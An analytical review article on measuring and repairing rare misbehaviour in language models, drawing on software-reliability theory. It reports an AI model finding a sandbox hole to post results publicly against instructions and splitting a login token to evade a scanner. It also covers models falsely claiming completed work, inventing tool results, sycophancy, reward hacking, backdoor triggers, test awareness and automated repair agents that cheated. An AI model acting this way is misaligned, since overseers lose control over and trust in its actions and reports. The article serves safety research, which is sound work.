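The third part is the hardest to deal with. If 1 query in 10,000 is of a risky kind, a test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 queries contains about ten. If the scores of ordinary queries contain no information about the risky kind, no method can forecast it from them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose retraining the model until the forecast works.

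It may also explain why the first experiments went better. All 100,000 queries about a substance came from one model following one instruction, so they were probably much more alike than prompts from thousands of people. The two papers also measured different behaviours in different models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the result on real prompts is the better guide to what a developer should expect.

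### What happens when the same problem is tried again and again

The forecasts describe many queries, each asked once. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied what happens when a model attempts each problem many times. They used data from an earlier study in which the open Pythia models made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems.

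If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. The attempts are independent because each reply is a fresh random draw, whereas successive inputs to software often resemble each other. Yet the average of this chance over all the problems fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of k.

The explanation lies in the hardest problems. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities, meaning how the problems are spread over different values of p, and suppose that near zero it behaves as C·p^(b−1), with b above zero. The average chance of still having no success after k attempts is

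**U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k · f(p) dp**

For large k, a problem can only remain unsolved if its p is not much larger than 1/k. In that range (1 − p)^k is very close to exp(−kp), so

**U(k) ≈ ∫ C · p^(b−1) · exp(−kp) dp**

Now substitute u = kp. Then p^(b−1) becomes u^(b−1)·k^(1−b), and dp becomes du/k. Together they give a factor of k^(−b), which can be taken outside the integral:

**U(k) ≈ C · k^(−b) · ∫ u^(b−1) · exp(−u) du = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)**

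The remaining integral, Γ(b), doesn't depend on k. As in Miller's formula, a mixture of exponentials with different rates flattens out even though each exponential falls steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power-law decline implies a density of this form near zero. If every problem had the same p, or if no p were below some minimum, the average would fall exponentially too.

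They fitted a·k^(−b) to minus the logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as U(k) once most problems are solved. The fitted curves imply these results:

| Model size | b | Solved after 1 attempt | After 100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.194 | 0.03% | 4% | 26% |
| 1 billion | 0.315 | 0.4% | 28% | 74% |
| 12 billion | 0.370 | 1.6% | 47% | 87% |

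At b = 0.37, halving the share of unsolved problems takes about 6.5 times as many attempts. The smallest model still failed on about three quarters of the problems after 10,000 attempts, so it had not reached the range that the derivation covers. Its b therefore describes the curve but not necessarily the density near zero. Even for the largest model, that density is estimated from about 16 unsolved problems.

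These hard problems have a thinner tail of rare cases than software faults do. With b = 0.37, each tenfold band of success probability holds 43% as many problems as the band above it. Among the more frequent faults in Adams's table, there were about 4.5 times as many faults with each tenfold drop in rate.

These values of b describe solving mathematics problems, which isn't misbehaviour, so they can't be carried over to harmful replies. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the pattern arises partly because test designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty. The derivation, however, applies to any behaviour if the density of its probabilities near zero can be measured.

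### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Measuring that density requires estimates for queries that almost never fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a version of this problem in which only the query is random, because the model always outputs its most probable token. They estimate the probability that a random query produces a particular token. A sample of n queries can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰ if both are far below 1/n.

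Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, fix the query instead and estimate how often the reply is harmful. They first sent five small open models 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training:

| Model | Questions with a harmful reply when the model always picks the likeliest token | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random ones |
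|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which replies were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. With 10,000 replies per question, a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would make a perfectly safe model appear to give a harmful reply to 63% of the questions. The result for Olmo limits how much of the table such errors can explain. Even if all of Olmo's "harmful" replies were false alarms, spread evenly over the questions, the judge would be wrong only about twice in 100,000 replies. Unless the judge was much worse on the other models' replies, most of the questions counted for the two Llama models and Qwen must have received a reply that really was harmful.

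To avoid sampling 10,000 replies every time, they used *importance sampling*. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, calculated from the difference between its activity on harmful and harmless examples. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by

**P(reply from the original model) ÷ P(reply from the unsafe version)**

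The average of these weights, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates the original model's probability of a harmful reply. If half the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each one, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version would contain about 250 harmful ones, whereas 500 from the original would probably contain none.

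The estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. There is no such check for much smaller probabilities, so errors there would go unnoticed. The estimate will usually be too low if the original model's harmful replies are of a kind that the unsafe version seldom produces. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

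Another approach divides a rare event into more common steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) revisits Wu and Hilton's problem for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It defines a series of levels progressively closer to the target output, estimates the chance of reaching each level from the one before, and multiplies these chances. If each of nine steps has a one in ten chance, the product is one in a billion, although no single step is hard to sample. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates that accounts for the consequences of both missed failures and false alarms.

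Dorman, Gillman and colleagues offer a general framework for estimating and exploring rare outputs in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). They tried it on the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that estimates how often a behaviour occurs under a stated distribution of prompts, using only the model's replies. Extrapolation still has an advantage over importance sampling and the method of levels because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, those two deliberately produce many failures, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe.

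### A query is not a fault

Angell and colleagues also had a language model reword 309 of the harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful reply. The rewordings asked for the same thing as the original questions, but they often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, the probability went from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording, a larger spread than between the most and least frequent classes in Adams's table.

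The rewordings also make one of their forecasts look better than it is. They used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. If they split the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, almost every question had versions in both groups, so the forecast was barely tested on new questions.

Some parts of the comparison with software hold up well. Queries correspond to inputs, and the mix of queries that people send corresponds to the usage profile. The overall rate of a behaviour is

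**Σ (share of all use that is query x) × (elicitation probability of x)**

In a program that always gives the same output for the same input, the second factor is 0 or 1. A fault covers a set of inputs, and its rate λ is their combined share of use. The closest equivalent in a language model would be a group of queries that fail for the same reason, with λ as the sum over the group. An elicitation probability describes only one query, so it isn't a fault rate.

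Failures can be distributed very differently across queries than across faults. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses, each with its own set of 100 queries that can trigger it, and all the queries are equally common. In each set, one query fails 10% of the time and the other 99 fail once in 100,000. The riskiest 1% of queries then cause 99% of the failures, but each weakness causes a tenth of them. A very uneven distribution across queries can therefore come from equally frequent faults, or even from a single fault.

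The misuse experiments can't rule this out. All 100,000 queries about one substance were attempts to get the same information, and the steep rise in risk among the top ten may only show that some wordings exploit one gap in the model's safety training better than others. Or each risky wording may work for a different reason. To find out, researchers would have to sort failures by cause, as Microsoft tried to do with its buckets, but a harmful reply doesn't come with a list of function calls to sort it by.

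## Misbehaviour in deployed language models, and what one fix changes

In software, a repair usually shows which failures share a cause, because they stop once developers correct one piece of code. A language model has no line of code that makes it flatter people. Researchers could count its weaknesses by kind of behaviour, by the set of inputs that triggers them, or by cause inside the model, and the three counts can be very different.

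### One incident, counted three ways

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier chats and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

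The number of faults in this update depends on the unit:

- *Kinds of behaviour.* There is one if sycophancy counts as a single kind. There are five if flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, all of which OpenAI lists, count separately.
- *Triggering inputs.* There are too many to list, since ChatGPT praised "virtually any user idea", according to VentureBeat (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations and got a reply that celebrated hunger. One could group inputs by type, and Anthropic has a method that searches for categories of query that reliably lead a model to misbehave. But the number of groups then depends on how finely one divides them.
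- *Causes.* There is one if the weakened reward signal is the cause, and three if feedback, memory and fresher data each contributed. The system prompt may be a fourth. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker compared the prompts from before and after the withdrawal and claimed to have found changes that could explain the flattery.

Counting repairs doesn't establish how many faults caused the sycophancy. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm, and then restored the previous model. Restoring it undid every change at once, so this shows only that the cause was somewhere in the update. If two of the changes produced the sycophancy only in combination, removing either would have been enough to stop it, just as either of two unrelated fixes stopped some failures in NASA's radar-tracking programs.

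Willison (2025), a software developer, called the incident "an AI personality bug". That describes what users experienced but doesn't identify what a developer would have to repair. The best unit for comparing AI misbehaviour with Adams's faults is a cause that one repair can remove, because only the rate of such a cause shows how much misbehaviour the repair would prevent. Developers instead publish rates for kinds of behaviour, probably because they can recognise these in a transcript.

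### How often known kinds of misbehaviour occur

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. They used another model, GPT-5 Thinking, to check the last reply in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For some kinds, GPT-5 Thinking also checked GPT-5.4's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it replies. IT Brief UK and AI News give figures for a separate system that monitors OpenAI's own coding agents.

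| Kind of misbehaviour | Cases per 100,000 | Out of | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 322 | GPT-5.4 replies in ChatGPT | GPT-5 Thinking, from reply and reasoning |
| Claims to have completed a task without doing so | 259 | same | same |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 247 | same | same |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 207 | same | same |
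| Disallowed sexual content | 110 | same | GPT-5 Thinking |
| Abusive content about protected groups | 39 | same | same |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 35 | same | GPT-5 Thinking, from reply and reasoning |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | same | GPT-5 Thinking |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | same | same |
| States in its reasoning that it is being tested | 2.2 | same | GPT-5 Thinking, from reply and reasoning |
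| Moderate-severity alerts from coding agents | at most about 10 | Tens of millions of coding sessions | Automatic monitor, then human review |
| Highest-severity alerts from coding agents | none seen | same | Automatic monitor |

The ChatGPT rates differ by a factor of nearly 150, or just over two orders of magnitude. The monitor flagged no case of the highest severity in at least ten million coding sessions, so if it misses nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about three in ten million. Including that rate would widen the range to four orders of magnitude or more. But a session can contain hundreds of actions, so a rate per session isn't comparable with a rate per reply. Many of the moderate alerts also came from staff deliberately trying to provoke the agents.

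The lowest rates are the least certain, since one false alarm per 100,000 replies would account for nearly half of the 2.2 in the table. The rates also depend on how the behaviour is defined. In the earlier model GPT-5.2, the rate of reasoning about being tested was 10 per 100,000 when measured with the same category and 18 with a separate monitor. A third monitor, which looked for any reasoning about how people oversee the model, gave 120. The ChatGPT figures leave out business customers, conversations with attachments and users who don't let OpenAI learn from their data.

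For longer tasks, there are reports of incidents but no rates. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work for very long periods. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and then posted them on the public site GitHub. In another, it split a login token into two pieces to get it past a scanner. Earlier models usually gave up at such obstacles.

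Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable alone, so a count of bad replies could miss the sequence. A rate per task or per hour would be a better measure, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the model attempted, so readers can't calculate the rate per task.

### Why these rates are not a rate distribution

The four most frequent kinds of misbehaviour in Williams and colleagues' list account for 72% of the flags, which looks much like a few frequent faults causing most failures. This unevenness depends on who drew up the list as well as on the model. All four kinds are forms of dishonesty about facts or about the model's own work, and another researcher might have combined them into one kind or divided them by subject into hundreds of rarer ones. An IBM engineer had less freedom to combine or divide faults, because each fault came with its own fix.

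The list also omits kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues searched the GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds and found none. The search should have found any kind that occurs in more than about 3 replies per 100,000, assuming it catches every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. A rarer kind could still affect many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. If each of them received only one reply a week, a kind of misbehaviour just below that rate would occur about 14,000 times a week.

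Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 13 of the 20 misbehaviour rates rose and seven fell. Invented or misstated tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18. But a new version contains many changes, so we can't tell from these figures what any one of them did. Rates also drifted while a model was in use, often by more than the difference between one model and the next. Changes in what people asked or updates to the system prompt could explain this.

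### Narrow training with broad effects

Miller assumes that a fix removes one fault and doesn't affect the others. This is false for bad software fixes, and there is more reason to doubt it for language models, because training adjusts numbers that the model uses for every reply.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile replies about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

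Other groups have reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, even in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that they link to a "toxic persona" and that largely controls the effect. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

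These models began to misbehave in many ways at once, and one repair stopped all of it. If faults are counted by cause rather than by kind of behaviour, the models had only one. But the researchers had created the misbehaviour with a single intervention, so it is unsurprising that a single repair could remove it. The misbehaviour of an ordinary model may have many separate causes.

### Ten failures, repaired one at a time

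In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to repair ten failures that models already had, including sycophancy, deception and *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. For each failure, they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that clearly showed it.

Five AI agents then looked for a repair for up to 48 hours. Each agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could not use test questions or answers from a stronger model. The score combined three to five public tests, and for each test it measured

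**share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)**

Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test fails to improve. A separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow instructions.

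For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the result on a further test the agents had never seen, but the repairs were far from complete. According to Anthropic, the best method for deception closed 85% of the gap, while the best for sycophancy closed only 26%.

Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which another model invents scenarios to provoke a failure and scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. Most methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Earlier, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reported in *A3* that an automated agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safety training).

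The agents proposed 1,601 methods, 39 of which involved cheating, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

### What else the repairs changed

Anthropic writes in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell after all ten repairs, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Each fall was small enough to be chance, and the check couldn't reliably detect falls below about 11 to 13 points. But ten falls out of ten are hard to explain by chance. If the repairs had no effect and the measurements were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. The probability is somewhat higher here because the ten comparisons share five original models.

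The repairs also carried over to other tests less well when the agents had only one test to optimise. One team closed 71% of the gap on a single test of prompt injection, but its method closed only 2% of the gap on a second test of the same failure and widened it by 12% on a third. Three teams each optimised a single jailbreak test, and their best methods hardly changed the average result on tests they hadn't seen. Either "jailbreaks" covers several weaknesses with different causes, or these methods taught the model to recognise one style of attack. In both cases, a better score on one test doesn't mean that the failure has gone.

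The main experiments can't show whether repairing one failure also repairs another, because Chen and colleagues scored each method only on tests of the failure it targeted. In two larger experiments, they had agents work on ten failures at once, in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The average Petri score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 in the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 in the larger one. About a third of the methods tried on the smaller model improved all ten scores, as did 62% of those tried on the larger one. The score for help with causing harm got worse most often, but the setbacks were usually small.

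The model could improve much more if it also refused more harmless requests. For the smaller model, the highest-scoring method got more than twice the score of the best acceptable one, but the researchers rejected it for this reason. Refusing more looks good in a test full of harmful requests but much worse in ordinary use. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Over 2,000 requests, halving the harmful replies prevents at most one of them, while refusing another 1% of harmless requests adds about 20 unnecessary refusals. Most of these new failures would be far less serious than a harmful reply.

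### Shared causes or hidden failures?

The joint experiments offer some support for a shared cause. So does an experiment in which an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model's score over ten failures reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. If so few examples can improve ten behaviours, the behaviours may have something in common. But the agent optimised for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and it may have combined several small repairs instead of finding one common cause.

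In a more specific example, OpenAI's long-running model became worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, and training it to remember them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. Forgetting could lead to many different violations, most of them perhaps too rare for anyone to have seen, so this one fix could prevent violations that nobody had listed. In software, by contrast, engineers usually have to wait for nearly a thousand separate failures to find a thousand rare faults.

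A repair can also remove a failure only from the situations that people test. Betley and colleagues produced a version of their model that misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, so ordinary questions did not reveal the problem. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

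A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has affected the results of alignment tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of the records in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference could learn to behave well only in tests, though the ability alone doesn't show that it has done so.

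OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how hard it is to judge a repair from outside. Transformer reports that the model never cheated in a test designed to induce cheating on hard problems, under conditions like those that had led to a security incident at the company Hugging Face. In a broader simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks by its own staff, OpenAI counted about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

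Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, was not encouraged that specific misbehaviours had fallen from high rates to almost zero. If training had removed the tested behaviour more thoroughly than its cause, that would explain the gap between the two results. But the broader simulation also covers other kinds of misbehaviour, which may have other causes, so the gap alone doesn't show that the narrow fix was superficial.

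On present evidence, retraining often changes several behaviours at once, so the assumption that one fix removes one fault fits it poorly. Its effect on rare behaviours is still unknown. Chen and colleagues selected models that scored no higher than 90% on any of the chosen safety tests, which averaged about 200 questions each. These failures are far more frequent in the tests than any of OpenAI's 20 kinds of failure are in ordinary conversations, and a test of this size would almost never show a failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies.

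### Measurements that would help to decide

The simplest next step would be to test each of Chen and colleagues' ten repairs on all ten failures. A shared cause would be more plausible if repairing deception also reduced sycophancy and privacy violations without increasing refusals, and separate causes would be more plausible if each repair helped only with its own failure. Researchers could also collect queries that produce failures, sample many replies to each before and after several different repairs, and group the queries that improve together, much as NASA's researchers reran failing inputs to identify faults. Each group would be closer to a software fault than a kind of behaviour is.

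Measuring how a repair affects ordinary use requires real conversations. Williams and colleagues' method takes a real conversation up to the user's latest message and has a new model write the next reply. Two versions of a model that differ only in one repair could answer the same messages, and a grader could count all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each version's replies.

The simulation has to match real use closely. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live service. A failure can therefore seem almost gone in a test even if the model isn't hiding it.

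A trial that randomly assigns real users to one version or the other would avoid this problem, if it is safe enough to run. It would also have to measure the right things. The sycophantic GPT-4o passed a small trial of this kind because OpenAI measured whether users liked the replies.

Measuring whether a repair has reduced a rare behaviour takes very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair has halved a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a developer needs about 470,000 replies from each version. If the behaviour occurs once in a million replies, the developer needs about 47 million from each. A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect that many. Outside researchers can use the public WildChat collection, but it has only about a million conversations, most of them with models from 2023 and 2024.
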